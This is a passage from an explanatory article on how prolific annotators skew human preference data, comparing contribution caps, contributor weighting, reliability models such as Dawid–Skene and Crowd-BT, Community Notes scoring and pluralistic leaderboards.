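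Some participants lost count, misunderstood the instructions or had technical problems. Kirk and colleagues therefore also defined a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations, in which each of 1,246 people has either three or six. We calculate from these totals that 977 people have six and 269 have three. The effective number of people is about 1,183, or 95% of the actual number.

Balancing the conversation types meant excluding the 254 people who hadn't tried all three. A minimum requirement like this can remove light contributors altogether, whereas a cap keeps everyone and reduces only the largest contributions.

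Pick-a-Pic is closer to the volunteer projects. On its website, people write a prompt, choose between two AI-generated images and continue for as long as they like. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) limited each user to 1,000 interactions and periodically raised the limit. They describe this as one of several protections against misuse, along with requiring a Gmail or Discord account and banning people who judged unreasonably fast.

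The project collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users, an average of about 152 each. If the limit had stayed at 1,000 interactions per user and each interaction had produced one ranking, the top 1% of users could have supplied at most 6.6% of the rankings. The limit rose over time, so the real share could be higher.

Kirstain and colleagues applied a much stricter limit to their validation and test sets, which together contain 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, with one comparison per prompt. The training set has an average of 133 comparisons per user. In training, they gave less weight to comparisons whose prompts appeared often. This prevented one prompt from dominating, but someone who wrote many different prompts could still have a large influence.

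A scoring model trained on data limited to 1,000 interactions per person predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts. Without a comparison to a model trained on unlimited contributions, these results don't show what the limit achieved. People in the test set could also have other prompts in the training set, so the model's accuracy may not hold for new users.

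More recent datasets set quotas in other ways. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) paid people $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers, chosen so that everyone had a similar amount to read. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes a survey, separate from its main dataset, in which each respondent judged 20 randomly assigned sets of answers out of 60. Random assignment also stops enthusiasts from dominating a favourite topic, which a cap alone doesn't do.

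*DialFork* (2026), a study of errors in AI customer-service conversations, matched quotas to volunteers' free time. Its 31 volunteers initially received between 5 and 60 conversations each, and several asked for more when they finished. Quotas set this way may suit the volunteers, but they preserve much of the inequality. Even before anyone asked for more, the effective number of contributors could have been as low as about nine, depending on how many people took large quotas.

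### What researchers have measured

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when fewer people decide. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 participants at random from their representative samples, chose the chatbot that these people rated highest, and checked how well it suited the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a chatbot that the whole sample liked less. This result supports the case for a higher effective number of contributors, but the experiment varied the number of people and didn't cap anyone's contributions.

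*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how discarding data affects a language model. The researchers trained a small model on emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender had written two emails, but one had written 5,049. They varied the number of emails used per sender and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. Without privacy noise, perplexity was 23.0 with two emails per sender, 19.9 with five and 19.5 with ten, so most of the improvement came from going from two emails to five.

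With strong privacy protection, five emails per sender worked better than ten, as the trade-off between noise and data would suggest. But Chua and colleagues repeated emails from people who had too few, so they equalized the number of examples per sender rather than only capping the largest contributors. They also measured how well the model predicted emails, not whose preferences it learned.

Keeping each sender's ten longest emails gave slightly better results than choosing ten at random. Random selection is safer for preference data, because selecting comparisons by the length of the answers could change the apparent preference for long answers.

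Chua and colleagues also drew a new sample from each person at every training step, instead of once at the start. With ten emails per sender and no privacy noise, this reduced perplexity from 19.5 to 18.6, probably because the model saw more varied text. Capping each person's data at every step can therefore limit their influence on that step while still using much of what they contributed.

Very tight caps at collection would also prevent some research. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons to study how well a system could learn each person's taste. It set aside 50 comparisons from each user for testing and trained on the rest, so a quota of 50 would have left nothing for training. *ResponseRank* similarly warns that only one or very few comparisons per annotator would undermine its method, which relies on comparing judgements by the same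 person.

### Evading caps, and who loses from them

People can avoid a cap by opening more accounts. If each of the ten prolific people in the example spread their labels over ten accounts, a cap of 100 per account would remove nothing, and 60% of labels would still favour long answers. A tighter cap of 10 per account would give some protection, reducing this share to 44%.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) concludes that a project can't fully stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many real people to vote, and can only make manipulation more expensive, for example by requiring a bot test before each vote. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) suggests letting only a random subset of users rate each note on Community Notes, where any eligible account can currently rate any note. An attacker would then need many more accounts to influence a particular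 note. OpenAssistant could have used this approach for rankings, but Chatbot Arena can't easily do so because each visitor judges answers to their own prompt.

Most prolific contributors aren't attackers, and they have little reason to open extra accounts unless a quota stops them from contributing. A quota could therefore make contributor records less accurate by encouraging enthusiasts to split their work across accounts. Capping how much of each person's data is used in training doesn't interrupt anyone, so it gives them less reason to do this.

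Caps based on IP addresses penalise people who share an address. If 200 of the light contributors shared one address, they would supply 18% of the labels with a cap of 100 per person, but only 1% with a cap of 100 per address. This would have little effect on the overall result unless their tastes differed from those of other light contributors. Capping by account avoids this problem, but requiring people to log in may put off casual visitors.

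A quota can turn away the people who keep a project going. With a cap of 100 labels per person, the example project would need 900 new people, each giving ten labels, to replace the 9,000 labels it lost. DialFork volunteers asked for more work, which shows that some people would willingly exceed a quota.

A quota is easier to justify when work is scarce, as at Kilonova Seekers, where it would have left more images for volunteers who arrived later. Chatbot Arena has no shortage of work, because visitors can always write another prompt. Projects with plenty of work can keep enthusiasts involved by limiting only how many of each person's labels are used in training, or by offering other tasks, such as moderation, to people who reach a quota. A project that plans to leave many of an enthusiast's labels out of training should tell that person.

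Sometimes only one person contributes to a rare language or topic. If that person gives 500 labels, a cap of 100 discards 400 of them. The model then learns less about that language or topic, and still learns only one person's preferences.

PRISM had only one participant from Iceland and two from Luxembourg, so its quota couldn't make those countries' results depend less on individuals. A project could exempt contributors like these from the cap until others join. It should also publish the number of people behind each language or topic, so that developers don't mistake one person's taste for a shared preference.

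## Weighting contributors instead of discarding their labels

A cap reduces prolific people's influence by leaving out some of their labels. Contributor weighting keeps every label but multiplies it by a factor that depends on who gave it. The simplest factor uses only the number of labels that person i gave, $n_i$:

$$w_i = n_i^{-a}$$

The developers choose $a$, usually between 0 and 1. Person $i$'s labels then have a combined weight of $n_i^{1-a}$. If $a$ is 0, every label counts once, which gives the per-label average. If $a$ is 1, each person's labels add up to one vote, which gives the per-person average. The table shows results for several values of $a$ in the running example, in which ten people give 1,000 labels each and 990 people give ten each. The last column compares the total influence of someone with three labels to that of someone with 1,000.

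| a | Share favouring long answers | Influence of three labels relative to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 23% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% |

Setting a = 0.5 gives the same result as a cap of 100 labels, because each prolific contributor counts ten times as much as a light one in both cases. However, weighting keeps the 9,000 labels that the cap discards. These extra labels hardly improve the estimate of this one rate, which has a standard error of about 0.9 points either way. They are more useful to a reward model, which also has to learn from the variety of prompts and answers.

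Weights based on a person's total number of labels have the same weakness within topics as a cap. In the earlier case where the prolific people gave most of the programming labels, 66% of the weight on programming questions still favours long answers when a = 0.5, falling to 46% when a = 1.

### Weights that depend on how much people differ

If the aim is the most precise estimate of the average person's taste, we can derive the weights instead of choosing a. The variance of person i's observed rate is τ² for differences in taste between people, plus σ²/$n_i$ for the limited number of labels. The weighted average has the smallest variance when each person's weight is inversely proportional to the sum of the two:

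$$W_i \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_i}$$

Statisticians call this a random-effects weight because it treats each person's taste as a random draw. If people hardly differ, τ² is close to zero and the weight is nearly proportional to $n_i$, as in the per-label average. If they differ a lot, τ² is much larger than σ²/$n_i$ and everyone gets almost the same weight.

With the earlier values of 0.04 for τ² and 0.20 for σ², a contributor with 1,000 labels gets a weight of 24.9, one with ten gets 16.7 and one with three gets 9.4. About 41% of the total weight then favours long answers. No contributor's weight can exceed 25, which is six times the weight of someone with a single label.

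The derivation assumes that taste is unrelated to activity. This is false in the example, and the result is close to the per-person average only because τ² is large enough to make the weights nearly equal. If the developers believed that tastes had a standard deviation of two points instead of 20, the same formula would give 51%. They also can't estimate τ² from people who gave one label each, because a single choice doesn't separate someone's general taste from whatever else affected that choice. A project that suspects its enthusiasts are unusual should therefore use a value of a at or near 1, even if the formula gives a different one.

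### Using the weights in training

To train a reward model with weights, developers multiply each label's term in the loss by the weight of the person who gave it:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_j w_{p(j)} \log \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_j,\,y_j^+) - r(x_j,\,y_j^-))}}}{\sum_j w_{p(j)}}$$

Here p(j) is the person who gave label j. For random-effects weights, $w_i$ is $1/(n_i\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, which is the person's weight divided by the number of labels they gave.

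Very unequal weights can make training unstable. Suppose the 990 light contributors had given only one label each. With a = 1, each of those labels would count 1,000 times as much as a label from a prolific contributor. Reward models usually train on small batches. A batch of 64 labels would include about six from light contributors on average, and those six would have 99% of the weight in that training step. Some batches would include only one or two, so a single careless vote could determine the direction of the step. The reward model might also memorise these labels instead of generalising from them.

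Developers can reduce the problem by using a smaller a or limiting the largest weights. Survey researchers also limit large weights. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, trimmed the extreme weights in a survey of Twitter users because unequal weights inflate the variance of estimates. Developers can also pick a person at random at each step and then one of that person's labels. On average this has the same effect as a = 1 without any large multipliers, but it repeats the labels of one-time contributors very often, so the model could still memorise them.

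Arena's policy reweights votes to correct only for how often the platform shows each model, not for who votes. Arena could multiply each vote by a second factor based on who cast it, but outsiders can't do this with the releases that lack voter codes.

### Weighting people by estimated reliability

An older approach gives more weight to people who seem more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference labels where several people have judged each pair of answers. It works roughly as follows:

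1. Make a first guess at the true preference for each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. For each person, calculate how often they chose A, B or a tie when the supposed truth was A, B or a tie. These nine proportions form the person's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible truth, giving more influence to people whose choices have been more informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

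Suppose one person with an estimated accuracy of 90% prefers the long answer, and two people with estimated accuracies of 60% prefer the short one. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the votes, the odds in favour of the long answer are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the long answer wins with fewer votes.

Huang and colleagues then average the three diagonal entries of each matrix to get a reliability score, and use the scores to measure agreement on each pair. Pairs on which reliable people agree count more in training. An evenly divided pair gets a weight of 0.5, and a unanimous pair gets a weight close to 1 at the more aggressive settings.

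A contributor who has given only three labels is hard to score. If all three match the consensus, the standard method may estimate that this person is never wrong and let them overrule any number of others. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for these models, notes that the standard method often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and uses prior assumptions about accuracy to avoid them. Volunteer data make the problem worse. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports that a related method performed poorly when annotators had few items in common and labelled very different numbers of them.

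Reliability weighting can help a great deal when there is a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with three judgements per item. The Dawid–Skene method recovered 88% of the correct labels, compared with 81% for majority vote. Without the adversaries, its advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points.

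Chatbot Arena has only one judge per prompt, so there is no majority to start from. Crowd-BT avoids this difficulty by comparing people's choices with the overall scores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed it by adding one number to the Bradley–Terry model for each person, $\eta_k$, the chance that person k agrees with the true preference:

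$$P(k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \eta_k\, p_{AB} + (1 - \eta_k)(1 - p_{AB})$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability. If η is 1, this is the ordinary model. If η is 0.5, the person's labels have no effect on the scores. If η is 0, the method reverses every label. Training starts by assuming that everyone is perfect, fits the scores, then alternates between fitting each person's η and refitting the scores.

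Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. They had limited each of their 624 annotators to 40 judgements to avoid a bias towards "a few prolific annotators", so they didn't rely on reliability scores to deal with unequal participation.

### When agreement is mistaken for accuracy

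In preference data, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Reliability weighting may then give the prolific group more influence, because its first estimate of the truth comes from the labels, many of which that group supplied.

Applying Crowd-BT to the running example shows how. Suppose that length is the only difference between answers, and that each prolific person chose the long answer in exactly 800 of 1,000 comparisons and each light contributor in exactly four of ten. At first everyone's η is 1, so the model estimates that long answers win 60% of the time. The light contributors disagree with this estimate more often than they agree, so their η falls to 0 and the model reverses their labels, which raises the estimate to 70%. After more rounds it settles at 80%, the prolific group's own rate. The ten prolific people then have an η of 1, while the other 990, who make up 99%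 of the contributors, have an η of one third, which is worse than chance.

The labels would fit equally well if short answers won 80% of the time and η were 0 for the prolific contributors and two thirds for everyone else. The method reaches the first solution only because most of the labels favoured long answers at the start. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the Dawid–Skene approach as "a popularity contest for labels", and here the prolific contributors supplied most of the labels.

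Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting point in simulations. When annotators were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly, compared with 17% for the plain model. Starting Crowd-BT from each person's accuracy on five pairs with known answers raised its accuracy to 90%. When no expert can supply those answers, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as known if more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% agree. But if the same enthusiasts judge most pairs, the pairs treated as known could simply reflect their taste.

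Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", though they say it needn't be a single objectively correct answer. Their method still lowers the influence of people whose labels often differ from that preference. Other research measures reliability with an annotator-specific number, β, that multiplies the difference between two answers' scores. A high β means the person's choices follow the shared scores closely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this measure reduces all differences between annotators to one number that stays the same in every context. Someone who likes short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions could look merely erratic.

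Comparing annotators with themselves is safer than comparing them with each other, because it doesn't penalise unusual tastes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes scoring annotators on whether they give the same judgement at different times, with different wording and with the answers in a different order, then multiplying their part of the loss by that score. But someone who contributed only three labels would rarely have judged anything twice, so a project would have to ask people to repeat some judgements.

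### Modelling each contributor

Developers can also let the model learn that people differ. One way is to add a personal term to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds of person k choosing A are

$$r_A - r_B + b_k\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's length and $b_k$ is how much more than average person k likes length. A penalty keeps the personal terms small unless there is enough evidence for them. In the simpler setting of the variance formula, the best estimate of someone's taste moves from the average towards their own rate by a fraction $n\tau^2/(n\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$. With three labels the fraction is 0.375, and with 1,000 it is 0.995. If the average is 40% and someone chose the long answer three times out of three, the estimate for that person is 62.5%.

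Personal terms can absorb the prolific group's unusual taste, so the shared scores describe people in general more than that group. Many people who each gave three labels can still influence the shared scores together, even though the model learns little about any one of them.

Larger models can learn more complicated labeling habits. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) keeps annotators' perspectives separate until the final prediction, and its method matched or outperformed standard models on seven subjective tasks. The annotator profiles that Deng and colleagues tested serve a similar purpose. A profile based on only three labels would depend heavily on which examples the person saw. Every annotator in their test data also appeared in the training data, so the experiments don't show how well the profiles work for new annotators.

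Developers who model individual contributors' preferences must still decide how much each person counts when they combine the predictions into one score to train a chatbot for everybody. They could weight everyone's predictions equally, but the predictions for people who supplied very few labels would be based mostly on other people's labels.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes combines a model of its raters with a rule about whose agreement counts. In the pilot version, then called Birdwatch, the notes with the most helpful ratings appeared under posts. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that this left it open to partisan rating. The replacement, which Wojcik and colleagues designed, predicts each rating with

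$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The overall average is μ, and $i_u$ measures how generous rater u is. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. What remains is $i_n$, the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. The original system published a note if $i_n$ was at least 0.40.

The fitting procedure penalises $i_n$ five times as heavily as $f_n$. Suppose that μ is 0.5 and only people with a viewpoint of +1 have rated a note, all of them as helpful. The model has to add 0.5 to the prediction. The penalty is smallest when about 0.42 of this is attributed to viewpoint ($f_n$) and 0.08 to general helpfulness ($i_n$), so the note doesn't appear. If people with viewpoints of +1 and −1 both rate the note as helpful, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, so almost all of the 0.5 goes to $i_n$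 and the note appears.

This system removes raters with fewer than ten ratings. In the pilot data, this rule and a minimum of five ratings per note left 3,261 of 7,544 raters. The system then fitted the model, gave each note a provisional result, and removed raters whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for note writers excluded about half of the remaining raters and ratings before the final fit.

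The algorithm balances viewpoints but does not adjust for how much each person rates. Frequent raters get only one vote per note, but they help decide the outcome of many notes and have more influence on which disagreement the viewpoint scale represents. The 66% rule also favours people who agree with the likely outcome, although that outcome already requires some agreement across viewpoints.

In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. Notes chosen by a supermajority of raters reduced agreement by 22%. They had used this survey to select the algorithm, so the 41% figure may overstate its effect. In a later survey, the reduction was about 26%.

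The system has since gained additional models for topics and groups, and a rule that excludes notes too closely tied to one viewpoint, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the system and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar requirement, that people who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful.

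A reward model built this way would measure something different from the per-person average. In the running example, it would treat length mainly as a matter of viewpoint and give little credit to either long or short answers. That could suit a chatbot meant not to favour one camp. The method needs many people to judge the same answers, so OpenAssistant's original rankings might have worked, but Arena's conversations, each judged by one person, would not.

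### Should everyone have equal say?

Statistical methods can identify which weights estimate the per-person average most precisely, but the decision to estimate that average is a value judgment. It is based on the view that people's preferences matter equally, however much free time they have.

There is a strong case for giving experts' labels more weight when answers can be right or wrong. Coyne argues that if annotators provide evidence about facts, developers should prioritise those with relevant knowledge and may exclude others. A chemist's judgement of two explanations of a reaction should count for more than a casual visitor's. Annotators need no special qualification if they provide evidence about a community's views. Coyne adds that agreement between annotators is then the wrong test of quality, because people with different views can be expected to disagree. This undermines weighting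 contributors by reliability on matters of taste.

Effort is a weaker basis for influence than expertise. Prolific volunteers have given the project their time and may understand the task best, so it seems fair to give them a greater say in how the project runs. But a chatbot trained on their labels also talks to people who never had time to contribute, and having time to rank answers doesn't give someone a better claim to decide how the chatbot should talk to everyone else.

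Setting a = 1 gives each volunteer an equal say, but people who never took part still have none. Equal weights also don't give volunteers the authority of elected representatives, which in Coyne's account would require a representative pool and probably the developers' consent.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its purpose. A project could weight judgements of accuracy by each contributor's expertise and count everyone's judgements of tone equally, as long as it asks about accuracy and tone separately. Chatbot Arena asks only which answer is better, so its votes combine the two.

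### Leaderboards that represent minorities

Even if everyone counts equally, a single ranking can fail to represent a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six chatbots. In one population, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In another, people's rankings are more varied, but every pair of chatbots gets the same vote totals as in the first. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with a, b and c at the top. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but they are the three least favourite chatbots of 40% of people in the first.

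Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. A leaderboard's top k models meet it if there is no model outside the group that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model in the group. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than one third, so the ranking is unstable. The condition counts each user once, so someone with 1,000 votes has no more weight than anyone else.

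The method builds the leaderboard in rounds. It first finds a few models that suit many people, then looks for models that suit people who are still poorly represented. It chooses which comparisons to show each person and requires a number of them roughly proportional to k, so three votes from someone who then leaves may be too few to be useful.

The mathematical guarantee is weak for short lists. For a single group of k models, it limits the unhappy fraction to about 16/k, which is meaningful only when k is above 16. The guarantee for a whole ranking is weaker still. The method did much better than its guarantee in a simulation with 20 leading models from Arena. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated stability for the top four and top five when the simulated users within each group had similar tastes, and for the top five when their tastes were somewhat more varied. The new rankings were stable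 in every case.

The simulated users came from Arena's July 2025 data, which don't identify voters. Haghtalab and colleagues made one group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories and sized each group in proportion to the number of comparisons in its category. If a few people wrote most of the prompts in a category, the simulation treated them as a large population. The method also has to choose its own comparisons, so it can't yet correct an existing dataset in which people gave different numbers of votes. Haghtalab and colleagues name this as a problem for future work.

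### How many times to ask the same person

Leaderboards could instead rank models by their average value to users. This would account for how strongly people feel, but it requires each person to compare the same two models more than once on the same task. In October 2026, Aiyer and Shao worked out how many repeats are needed.

The number of repeats needed depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average value between any two models, on a scale from 0 to 1. A straightforward method may need a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ can quadruple the repeats. Aiyer and Shao give better methods that need a number proportional to log(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds only a constant number of repeats, and they prove that no method can improve on this scaling.

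One of these methods replaces a simple count of wins with a score. If A wins W of d comparisons, the score is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{W}\right) - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-W}\right)$$

where an empty sum is zero. With three comparisons, a person who always chooses A adds 1.83, and one who chooses A twice adds 0.5. With only one comparison, everyone adds either 1 or −1, so the score can't register strength at all.

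Three repeats may still be too few. In the earlier case where a minority's strong taste for short answers outweighed the majority's milder taste for long ones, the expected score favours long answers until each person has made 12 comparisons. A randomised version needs far fewer on average because it stops early for most people, and it gives extra weight to the later comparisons of those who continue. In synthetic tests it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task, although it occasionally needed many more.

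To use any of these methods, Arena would have to ask some visitors to repeat comparisons. It would also have to accept that people with strong preferences count for more, which is another value judgment. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average value is the right goal.
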